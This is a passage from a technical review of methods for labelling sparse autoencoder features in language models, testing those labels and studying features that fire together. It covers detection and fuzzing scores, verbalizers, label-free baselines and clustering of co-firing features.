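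Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, in another 23% the two complemented each other, and in 13% they had no clear relation. But the comparison included only labels that had passed tests on both inputs and outputs, so the two kinds may agree less often across a whole dictionary.

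VocabProj treats the feature as if no other were active. To see the effect in the invented dictionary for "ferry", ignore normalization and suppose that the rows of *U* for "harbour", "office" and "soup" are (1, 0), (0.2, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Feature 2, "commuting", has the direction (0, 1), which gives these words scores of 0, 1 and 0.8, so "soup" appears to be one of the words it promotes. On "ferry", however, feature 1 is also active, and the whole vector (3, 1) gives scores of 3, 1.6 and −1. Feature 2 still adds 0.8 to the score for "soup", but if these were the only three tokens, the model would give "soup" a probability of under 2%.

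TokenChange runs the model on random passages, so the other active features are whichever ones those passages activate. An effect that depends on one particular other feature will mostly disappear in the average. Paulo and colleagues tried a version that tests the feature alongside the features that usually accompany it. They took passages in which the feature fires, cut each one off at the first token where it fires, increased its activation there and showed the explainer which next tokens became more likely. One feature they found this way makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. The explainer still isn't shown which other features were active, so its label can't indicate whether the effect depends on them.

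A feature's effect on the model's output can also help to label it when the activating texts look random. In a 2024 post about an early version of the pipeline, the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on function words and punctuation. The explainer found no pattern until it was given the information that the feature promotes "she", "her" and "herself". In general, though, giving the explainer extra information didn't raise scores significantly and tended to make the labels vaguer.

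### Labels from weights alone

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, characterize a feature as a pair of vectors, without using texts or an explainer. One vector reads from the model's activations (the feature's row in the encoder matrix *E*), and the other writes to them (its direction *d*). Multiplying the reading vector by the model's input token embeddings gives the tokens the feature recognizes. Multiplying the writing vector by *U*, after normalization, gives the tokens the feature promotes, as in VocabProj.

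This method outputs a list of tokens rather than a verbal label. A feature counts as "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens, which Liu and Deng measure by entropy. The list for one feature that passes includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "frozen". The list for another has variants of "ex", which are a coherent group of tokens but hardly express a concept.

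About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed on the output side, averaged over layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly passed as recognizers of input tokens, and those in late layers as promoters of output tokens. The percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer, but the pattern across layers was similar with other cutoffs. A feature that fails may still have a meaning, such as sarcasm, that no list of ten similar tokens would express.

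Because the method uses no texts, the list can't reflect the meaning of another feature that is active in the same passage. But the method assumes that a feature's weights show its effect regardless of which other features are active. Liu and Deng checked this on real text by setting semantic features to zero, one at a time, and measuring the change in the score of each feature's top token. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This confirms that the predicted effect persists when other features are active, though only on the passage where each semantic feature fires most strongly.

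### Verbalizers

A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn a feature's direction into a label. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the model a prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" and add the direction to its activation vectors on the last four tokens of the prompt:

h′ = h + 0.2 · n · d/‖d‖

Here *h* is the original activation vector on one of these tokens, and *n* is the average length of the four. The layers above that point learn to complete the prompt with the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia. After training, the verbalizer can label a new feature without any activating texts.

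A verbalizer based on Gemma 3 27B and trained on 48,000 examples produced labels that matched Neuronpedia's for 52%, 81% and 56% of the features in three test sets. Without this training, the same model's labels matched for less than 3%. The judge was lenient, since it also accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the original.

The training and test sets contain only features that a language model had already judged to have consistent activating texts and a specific, accurate label. Before this filtering, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary by hand. They found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the activating texts of 155, and inaccurate labels on another 22. The remaining 23, or 11.5%, had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. The agreement figures therefore measure the verbalizer's performance only on a favourable minority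 of features.

The verbalizer labels a feature from its direction alone, without information about its companions. But it was trained on labels that an explainer generated from whole passages, so if those labels tend to include the companions' meanings, the verbalizer may learn to include them too. Its labels are sometimes better than the explainer's. For a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", the verbalizer produced "forever", which was the most strongly activating token in every example.

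Meng and colleagues also gave the verbalizer two directions at once, though an explainer is rarely given more than one feature. A feature for exhaustion and one for deadlines produced "deadlines and exhaustion", and a feature for love and one for coffee produced "love of coffee". These examples were selected, and the team chose the pairs rather than taking features that were active together in a text. The examples show that a verbalizer can combine meanings, but "love of coffee" contains a relation that a sum of two directions does not specify. The verbalizer may have added it because it is the most natural way to connect the two words.

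*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with similar training but then tests the labels against the feature. The verbalizer writes several draft labels, and another model writes texts to fit each one. A draft's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the texts written for it. Further training teaches the verbalizer to prefer the highest-scoring draft to a plausible one with a lower score. This stage also leaves out difficult features, because it uses a feature only if at least one draft scored high and the drafts' scores differed enough.

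In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of the texts written from the resulting labels activated the labelled feature, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One feature had a default label about web development and programming instructions, and a text written from that label did not activate the feature. The new label names the Dart programming language, one of its libraries, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A text that included most of these in one sentence produced an activation of 136, above the recorded maximum of 81.

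That success doesn't show which of the items the feature responds to. The score depends on the single best text, so naming extra things that usually appear alongside the real trigger doesn't lower a draft's score. If other features represent those things, this reward could lead the verbalizer to include their meanings in the label.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

A better way to remove such extras is to look for texts that fit the label but fail to activate the feature. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to do this in a loop. The model drafts several labels from the ten examples that activate the feature most strongly. It then writes a test sentence for each draft, checks how strongly the sentence activates the feature, and accepts, rejects or revises the draft or tries another test.

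One feature in a Qwen model had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It does not fire on "won't" or "don't", and the revised label covers only "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, had a label about locks in multithreaded programs. These locks stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Tests confirmed that the feature fires on such code in several programming languages but not on a sentence about a door lock.

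In every layer tested, texts written from Han and colleagues' labels activated the features more often than texts written from Neuronpedia's labels. The largest improvement in success rate was from 12% to 67%. Predictions of activations on existing texts improved less, and in one layer they did not improve. The experiment covered only 40 features per model, ten from each of four layers.

The loop can separate a feature from another that is active with it if a test changes one and keeps the other. For example, "He turned the lock on the door" keeps the word "lock" but removes the programming context. However, GPT-5 has to come up with the right test without a list of the other active features, which might suggest one.

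In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. These are harder tests than random sentences. Almost any label about cooking will correctly exclude a random sentence about tax law, but a recipe that does not activate the feature can expose a label that is too broad. Close negatives are also likely to activate many of the features that usually activate alongside it, so a label that describes one of those features instead should fail on them.

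The cues that accompany a concept matter most when the label names something as broad as reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to respond to reasoning. They inserted tokens into texts and had a language model search for counterexamples. They argue that sparsity favours simple, stable cues over behaviour that takes many forms. A feature labelled as reasoning may therefore fire on a cue that often accompanies reasoning, rather than on reasoning itself. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports results consistent with this, and minimal changes in benchmark performance in a small steering study.

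Contrasting a feature with others would be a direct way to sharpen its label. EleutherAI tried something close to this when testing labels, taking counterexamples from features with similar directions to see whether a label was specific enough to distinguish its feature from these neighbours. But they acknowledged that the test did not thoroughly account for features that fire together. A passage on which a feature and its neighbour are both active is not a counterexample for either. None of the labelling methods described above gives the explainer a list of the other features active on the same tokens.

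### Several labels for one feature

Under the standard prompt, the explainer may not list several possible interpretations, so a feature with two unrelated triggers gets either a label for one of them or a vague label meant to cover both. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi instead divide a label into components, and Han and colleagues keep every draft label that passes testing. For one feature of a Qwen model, two drafts passed. One is the word "amnesty", and the other is a small group of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not "Amsterdam" or "hamster".

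If a feature is active for both "amnesty" and "Armstrong", two labels describe it more accurately than one, but the reader then has to decide which label applies on a given token. This is easy with the text at hand. A reader who has only the list of active features must use the labels of the other features to decide, perhaps choosing "amnesty" if a feature for prisons is active and "Armstrong" if one for space travel is. The feature's meaning on that token then depends on which other features are active.

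## How a label is tested against its own feature

A label implies a prediction about where its feature fires, so researchers can check it against texts that the explainer did not see. The label may turn out to be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers many texts on which the feature does not fire, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

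Recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the label covers. Precision is the share of the cases the label covers in which the feature fires. The broad label has perfect recall but low precision, and the narrow one has perfect precision but lower recall.

### Simulation

The oldest of these tests comes from the 2023 OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2. A language model reads the label and a text, then predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predicted ones *â* over all *N* tokens:

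r = (1/N) Σ (a − μ)(â − μ̂) / (σσ̂)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true activations, and μ̂ and σ̂ are those of the predictions. A perfect simulator scores 1, and one whose predictions are unrelated to the activations scores about 0.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small "top-and-random" sample. OpenAI used five texts with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. This sample favours broad labels. The top texts for the "stop" feature would all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and a random text seldom contains "stop", so a simulator given only the label "the word 'stop'" would make hardly any mistakes.

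Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculated the chance that five random texts would expose the mistake in the label "year 2000 and 2001" for a neuron that fires only on "2000". If 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the mistake goes undetected about 95% of the time.

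### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the predicted values with a yes-or-no judgement, reasoning that most of the variation in a sparse feature comes from whether it fires at all. In detection, a second language model, the judge, reads the label and decides which of several passages activate the feature. Their main comparisons used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 passages on which it did not fire, so a judge that guessed would get about half right.

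Detection includes weak activations, which simulation on top texts leaves out. But it tests whole passages, so a judge can accept the right passage for the wrong reason, such as its general topic. Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. The feature fires on the marked tokens in only some of the passages.

A label that names the right tokens but omits the context can do well on fuzzing. For example, the label "the word 'stop'" is enough for a judge to tell a marked "stop" from a marked "the". Detection can reveal the omission, but only if its non-activating passages happen to include something like "bus stop". Judges also struggled with fuzzing in EleutherAI's early experiments, largely failing to recognise wrongly marked passages even though the marks were on random tokens.

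Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels against about 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The costs differed much more. These are their estimates for testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at 2024 prices:

| Test | Llama 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
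| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At the Llama rate, detection for a million features would cost about $5,900, roughly 30 times the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing the labels. A cheaper test costs about $50 per 100,000 features. It uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors, then checks whether activating passages lie closer to the label than non-activating ones. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.32.

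Typical detection and fuzzing scores are between 0.7 and 0.8. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, report medians of 0.75 and 0.76 for features of Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly in one language. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall 0.64, so the labels missed more than a third of the activating examples.

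### Why rare features need harder tests

A balanced test has as many activating examples as non-activating ones, but ordinary text does not. Suppose that a label catches 95% of a feature's firings and wrongly accepts 5% of other tokens. On a balanced test its accuracy is 95%, and so is its precision. Now suppose that the feature fires on 0.1% of tokens in ordinary text. In a million tokens:

- the feature fires on 1,000, and the label catches 950 of them
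- the feature does not fire on 999,000, and the label wrongly accepts 49,950 of them

The label picks out 50,900 tokens, of which 950, or 1.9%, are right. In general, if the feature fires on a share *p* of tokens, and the label catches a share *r* of the firings and wrongly accepts a share *q* of the rest,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

For half of the accepted tokens to be right, *q* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%. A test with 100 non-activating examples can't measure an error rate that low. A label that wrongly accepts 1% of other tokens has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them, but its precision in ordinary text would be only 9%.

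Judging passages instead of tokens reduces the problem. If the same feature's firings were scattered at random, about 3% of 32-token passages would contain at least one, and applying the original error rates to passages would give a precision of 38%. Real firings often cluster in the same passage, so fewer passages would contain one and precision would be lower.

How much low precision matters depends on how the label is used. Someone who looks up a feature's label after it fires needs high recall, because the label has to fit that firing. They need high precision if, when a feature labelled "harmful requests" doesn't fire, they conclude that there is no harmful request.

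Templeton and colleagues tested only the first of these uses on a large scale. They picked four features by hand and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each fitted the feature's label. It rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the labels. But a test that uses only activating texts can't detect a label that is too broad. The team reported that it was harder to measure how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its label.

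In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested which scores fall when a label is too broad. They took units with known or well-fitting concepts and doubled the number of inputs marked as containing each concept by marking random others. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell for 99.8% of units. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating inputs, fell for only 54%. Correlation fell for 99.9% when inputs were sampled uniformly, but for 60% when the sample combined top-activating inputs with random ones.

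Most of these failures happen because the units are rarely active. In their simulations, the extra inputs noticeably changed every score except recall when a unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. But a better formula is not enough if the sample is still balanced. In the example above, even precision comes out at 95%.

### From predicting activations to predicting effects

Huang and colleagues asked whether a high simulation score means that a label is right about the model. They took 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons, all scoring at least 0.8 (roughly the top 0.6%). GPT-3.5 wrote words and phrases that fitted each label, and the researchers put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected ordinary texts on which the neuron fired. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on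 "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons represent the concepts in their labels. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of neurons represents the year, then copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran this kind of test on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had far larger effects in every task.

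The fault may lie with neurons rather than labels. Huang and colleagues doubted that neurons are the right unit, since a concept may be spread over many of them, and they never found a single neuron that changed the model's answer. Sparse features are supposed to solve this problem. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to say it was the bridge. They regard such results as compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the features, although they chose this feature because it was easy to interpret and set its activation far outside its natural range.

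Paulo and colleagues responded with a separate test, intervention scoring. They let the model write some text normally and some with the feature's activation changed, and measure how much more probable a judge finds the label after reading the altered text:

S = average of log p(label | altered text) − average of log p(label | normal text)

The comparison includes only interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities. Otherwise, a very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, an effect that is easy to describe whatever the feature normally does.

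Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one, and real labels scored higher than labels assigned at random. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that are hard to describe by their triggers are easier to describe by their effects. For example, the feature that makes a model write about reputation has a detection score of only 0.6. Because the test changes one feature at a time, other steering experiments are needed to find out whether the effects of several features combine.

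### Four measures of the same label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *FADE* that a single score can hide the reason why a label fails, and they combine four.

The first measure, clarity, uses texts that a language model writes to fit the label. Let *P* be the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a text drawn from ordinary data. Clarity is |2*P* − 1|, which is 0 if the written texts activate the feature more strongly half the time and 1 if they always do.

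Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts. A judge rates how strongly each text expresses the label (0, 1 or 2), and the calculation compares the activations on texts rated 2 with those on texts rated 0.

Purity uses the same ratings. It ranks the texts from strongest to weakest activation and averages the precision at successive points down the list. Precision here is the share of texts above a given activation that fit the label, so purity is low if unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly. This precision is close to recall in the earlier tests, because the activation is now used to predict whether a text fits the label.

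Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the model's output:

faithfulness = max(0, (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀))

R₀ is the share of the model's continuations that express the label when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share across the activations tried.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, comparing Neuronpedia's labels with their own.

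| Features in dictionary | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Their labels did better on the first three measures but hardly changed faithfulness, which was low throughout. Faithfulness is also a limited measure, since a feature that suppresses a concept gets no credit and the score doesn't reflect whether the altered text still makes sense.

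The measures can disagree when a label is too broad. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts written from the label did not activate the feature, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity, which were measured on natural texts, were high, probably because few of those texts mentioned any other kind of belt.

Tests that use written texts can also fail to detect that a label is too broad. If the label is "the word 'stop'" but the feature responds only to "don't stop", a language model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop", all of which would activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that these tests favour labels that are too specific, because a few written texts never cover everything that activates a feature.

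### Feature sensitivity

Clarity may be low because the label is imprecise or because the feature fails to fire on texts similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolated the second cause by leaving out the label. They showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. Adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

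Most features did well. But in a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features, 82 of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. This doesn't seem to be because the new passages imitated the real examples poorly. In a blind comparison, human raters found 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual activating passages.

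Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages exclude rare features and features that stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened their examples. The exclusions removed 79% of the features at the largest size. Tian and colleagues think the exclusions may favour simple features, so the true averages could be lower.

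No short label will predict a feature well if the feature has low sensitivity, for example if it fires on some texts about watermelons but not on others that look the same to people. One known cause is absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. Whether a general feature's label holds on a given text can therefore depend on which more specific features the dictionary contains.

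### Random models and random directions

A high score may not show that a feature captures something the model has learned, because controls that should score badly can also score well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites two studies of such controls. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights score close to dictionaries from trained transformers. Korznikov and colleagues found much the same for dictionaries whose feature directions are random. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Korznikov study as also finding that dictionaries with good reconstruction and sparsity may detect only a small part of the true features.

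The labels can be correct despite these results. Even a transformer with random weights gives every token its own vector, so a feature can fire reliably on one word or a group of words, and a label that names those words will pass detection. That label correctly describes what triggers the feature, but the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the model has learned. Detection and fuzzing were designed to test only whether a label matches the feature's triggers.

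Intervention scoring is a partial answer, since it did separate trained features from random ones. But the random control was an untrained autoencoder on a trained model, so the result is more direct evidence about random directions than about random transformers.

### Scores that a rule can earn without the label

Chen's own study examines whether a simple rule can pass these tests without using the label. It uses fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 features, each with 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. In an activating passage, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In a non-activating passage, it marks random tokens, as many as the feature activates on, even weakly, in an average activating passage. The non-activating passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

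Chen's rule accepts a passage unless it has exactly as many marks as the software gives to non-activating passages. Over 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels. To apply this rule, one must know the number of marks on non-activating passages in advance. A version that uses only the marks in each test scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but the result on a small set of Gemma features was inconclusive.

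Simulation has a similar weakness. In OpenAI's top-and-random samples for 400 neurons, a predictor that assigns every token its text's true average activation scores 0.288, although it has no information about which tokens matter. GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. No real simulator has the true averages, but the comparison shows how much a simulator can score just by telling the top texts from the random ones. Detection doesn't use marks, so it avoids the problem with them.

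Chen's further experiments suggest that the judges mostly didn't rely on counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance (0.499), but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on the marks, since it was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if the central token was unmarked, though such passages may simply be harder to judge.

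Chen also ran simulation on new texts without the position cues, using a commercial model called Jev. The average correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so a score can depend on the label. Chen concludes that the stored scores are weak evidence of how good the labels are in absolute terms, but does not find that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. Chen proposes reporting every score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

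### Would a second test give the same score?

An individual label's score may also change between repeated tests. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features of the models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying the texts, the random choice of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. They measured agreement as the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between features. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and they regard anything below 0.5 as poor.

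Detection was the most stable of the tests. Its agreement was 0.82 in Pythia and 0.93 in Apertus when only the wording of the label changed, and 0.75 and 0.85 when the explainer changed. With a new random set of examples from the same texts, agreement fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance, or less. Fuzzing was unreliable in every comparison, even when only the wording changed.

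Averages were much steadier, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A dictionary's average score is therefore more informative than the score of any one of its labels, although the individual score is the one that matters to a person reading that label.

Some instability is legitimate, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But that difference can't explain the effect of redrawing examples from the same collection. Low agreement could partly mean that most features are about equally easy to describe, so a little noise reorders them. Van der Ben and colleagues used only a few hundred features from one layer of each model, with one judge, and they don't claim that the results hold more widely.

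### Good labels and good sets of labels

All of these tests compare one label with one feature, whereas a reader of an activation uses dozens of labels at once. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, about 65 are active on a token. If every label had the error rates of the earlier example, about 62 of the active features and 1,250 of the inactive ones (5%) would have labels that fit a typical token. Each label would score 95% on a balanced test, yet someone with the text and the full list of labels could not work out which features were active.

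More precise labels would shorten that list of false candidates but would not solve the binding problem of which shape is red and which is blue. Two features could also have the same label and both pass. Discrimination scoring addresses this by testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from others. To test a whole set of labels, a judge would have to read the labels of all the features active on a token together and predict something about the complete activation, such as what the model will do next.

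## Features that fire together

Two labels may appear on the same token by coincidence or because their features usually fire together. If features *i* and *j* are independent, both should fire on a share P(i)P(j) of tokens. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared this prediction with actual counts for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For one layer of GPT-2, they used seven dictionaries, doubling in width from 768 to 49,152 features, to see how the result changes with width.

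They concluded that most features are close to independent, but a minority form clusters that fire together more often than they would by chance. The counts were more spread out than they would be if features were independent. Many pairs fired together less often than expected. Some fired together more often, but these pairs became less common as the dictionaries grew.

The evidence of independence is weakest for the widest dictionary, which has 49,152 features. About 30 of them are active on an average token, so each fires on about 0.06% of tokens on average. Two independent features that fire this often would fire together about once in 2.7 million tokens. In a sample of 2 million tokens, roughly the size Clarke and colleagues used, such a pair has almost an even chance of never firing together, so a count of zero hardly distinguishes independent features from features that fire together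 less often than chance.

### From pairs to clusters

Clarke and colleagues found clusters in four steps:

1. Count the tokens on which each pair of features fires together. In GPT-2 they ignored activations below 1.5, to reduce noise.
2. Convert the counts to Jaccard similarities, because a few features fire on so many tokens that they coincide with almost everything.
3. Draw a graph in which each feature is a point and each similarity is a line between two points.
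4. Remove the weakest lines until the largest connected group has at most 200 features.

Features with no lines left count as isolated, and the remaining groups are the clusters. In Gemma, many features fired on the special token that opens every text. This produced strong but meaningless links, so the team excluded special tokens. As the GPT-2 dictionaries grew, the clusters shrank and contained a smaller share of the features, though this share eventually levelled off.

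The cut-off in step 4 depends on the size of the largest group. A feature is therefore isolated if its links all fall below that cut-off, which is a weaker condition than statistical independence.

The choice of similarity measure matters too. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five measures, including two that behave quite differently from Jaccard similarity. The overlap coefficient divides the number of joint firings by the number of times the rarer feature fires. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables, so it is zero for independent features. This table applies them to three invented pairs:

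| Pair (share of tokens on which each fires) | Joint firings relative to chance | Jaccard | Phi | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" (5%) and "bird" (1%) | 20 times | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1 |
| "animal" (5%) and "penguin" (0.01%) | 20 times | 0.002 | 0.04 | 1 |
| two independent features (5% and 1%) | equal | 0.008 | 0 | 0.05 |

The "penguin" feature never fires without the "animal" feature, yet the pair has a lower Jaccard similarity than two unrelated features. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly to give less weight to pairs in which one feature fires whenever the other does. But wider dictionaries tend to have more narrow features like "penguin", so part of the decline in clustering may come from this choice of measure.

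### Composition

Counts can identify features that fire together, but learning how firing together affects their labels requires reading examples. Clarke and colleagues read examples for a selection of clusters and found two main patterns, composition and ambiguity. In composition, the features together have a meaning that none of them has alone.

A clear example is a cluster of features in a Gemma dictionary that fire on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One feature responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and both fire on phrases for amounts in between. When the "some of" feature is stronger, the phrase is typically something like "many of", and when the "all of" feature is stronger, it is more like "almost all of".

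The labels "some of" and "all of" are each accurate for their own phrase, but they are incomplete when the features fire together on "most of". A reader can work out that meaning only by treating the two activations as positions on a scale, which is not in either label.

Another feature in the same cluster has a misleading label. The feature is active throughout the cluster, including on "all of", but when examined alone it seems to respond to "one of", as in "one of our most popular packages". A reader who relies on the label will wrongly conclude that every phrase about amounts involves "one of".

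A cluster for days of the week in the first layer of GPT-2 also contains a feature that is easy to mislabel. Seven of its eight features each respond to one day. The eighth responds to "Tuesday", but also to other days when the token has no space before it. Whether there is a space mostly depends on punctuation and layout. The feature looks like a second "Tuesday" feature if it is judged by the tokens it promotes and the texts that activate it most strongly. But on "Friday" without a space, it is about as active as the "Friday" feature, so one active feature would be labelled "Tuesday" and the other "Friday".

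Clarke and colleagues found the same structure in features for months and for pairs of forms such as "-ise" and "-ize" or "German" and "Germans". Each cluster has a central feature that marks the variation and others that identify the word. The feature mislabelled "Tuesday" could be correctly labelled "Tuesday, or any weekday without a space before it", but a labeller is unlikely to think of that without seeing the other seven features.

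A feature's strongest examples can also mislead when one word is much more common than related words. Three features in a later layer of Gemma have "first" among their strongest examples. Clarke and colleagues wrote prompts with equal numbers of "first", "second", "third" and so on. One feature responded most strongly to "first", but the other two responded about equally to all the ordinal words.

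It is uncertain whether such combinations come from the model or from the dictionary. A small dictionary may have room only for separate features for "red" and "circle", while a larger one can give "red circle" its own feature. The "of" cluster has a counterpart in a sparser dictionary for the same layer, which has about 22 active features per token instead of 80. There the phrases form more distinct categories, with less mixing of features. At least some of the composition therefore depends on how the dictionary was trained.

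### Ambiguity

In other clusters, each feature represents one possible reading of a word. A GPT-2 cluster responds to "how" and separates three uses: degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how doctors can ethically use") and questions ("How did you guys meet?"). Clear cases mostly activate the features for one use. In ambiguous cases, such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, activation splits between features for different uses.

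A Gemma cluster similarly divides possessive apostrophes by the kind of owner, which can be a thing ("the result's significance"), a generic person ("the sellers' promise"), or a named person or group ("Fisher's exact test"). Between these categories, one feature weakens as another strengthens.

The separate labels are still sound here, because each correctly describes one reading, but they combine differently. A yellow shovel is both "yellow" and "shovel", while an ambiguous "how" may be a question *or* a statement about degree. A reader who joins the labels for "how" with "and" will misread the token, and the list of activations does not indicate whether to use "and" or "or".

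Clarke and colleagues suggest that the relative strengths of such features could measure the model's uncertainty about a word. This could help check whether a model has detected that an instruction is ambiguous. However, two features can also fire because both labels are true. For example, "How important are early …" is both a question and about degree, so both features firing there would not indicate uncertainty.

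Sentences in which context makes a word's meaning clear would provide a control. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) evaluates dictionaries on such sentences, with the same word taking different meanings in different contexts. If features for rival senses often fired together even in these sentences, their joint firing would be poor evidence of uncertainty.

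### Shared topics

Some features fire near each other only because their concepts belong to the same subject. Counting over longer stretches of text makes this easier to see. Li and colleagues ran a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,000 features on 50,000 documents, and counted two features as occurring together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

"The Geometry of Concepts" grouped features by how often they occurred together. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Features in the same group also tended to have similar directions, far more than chance would explain. Of the measures of co-occurrence tested, the phi coefficient produced the groups that best matched the features' directions.

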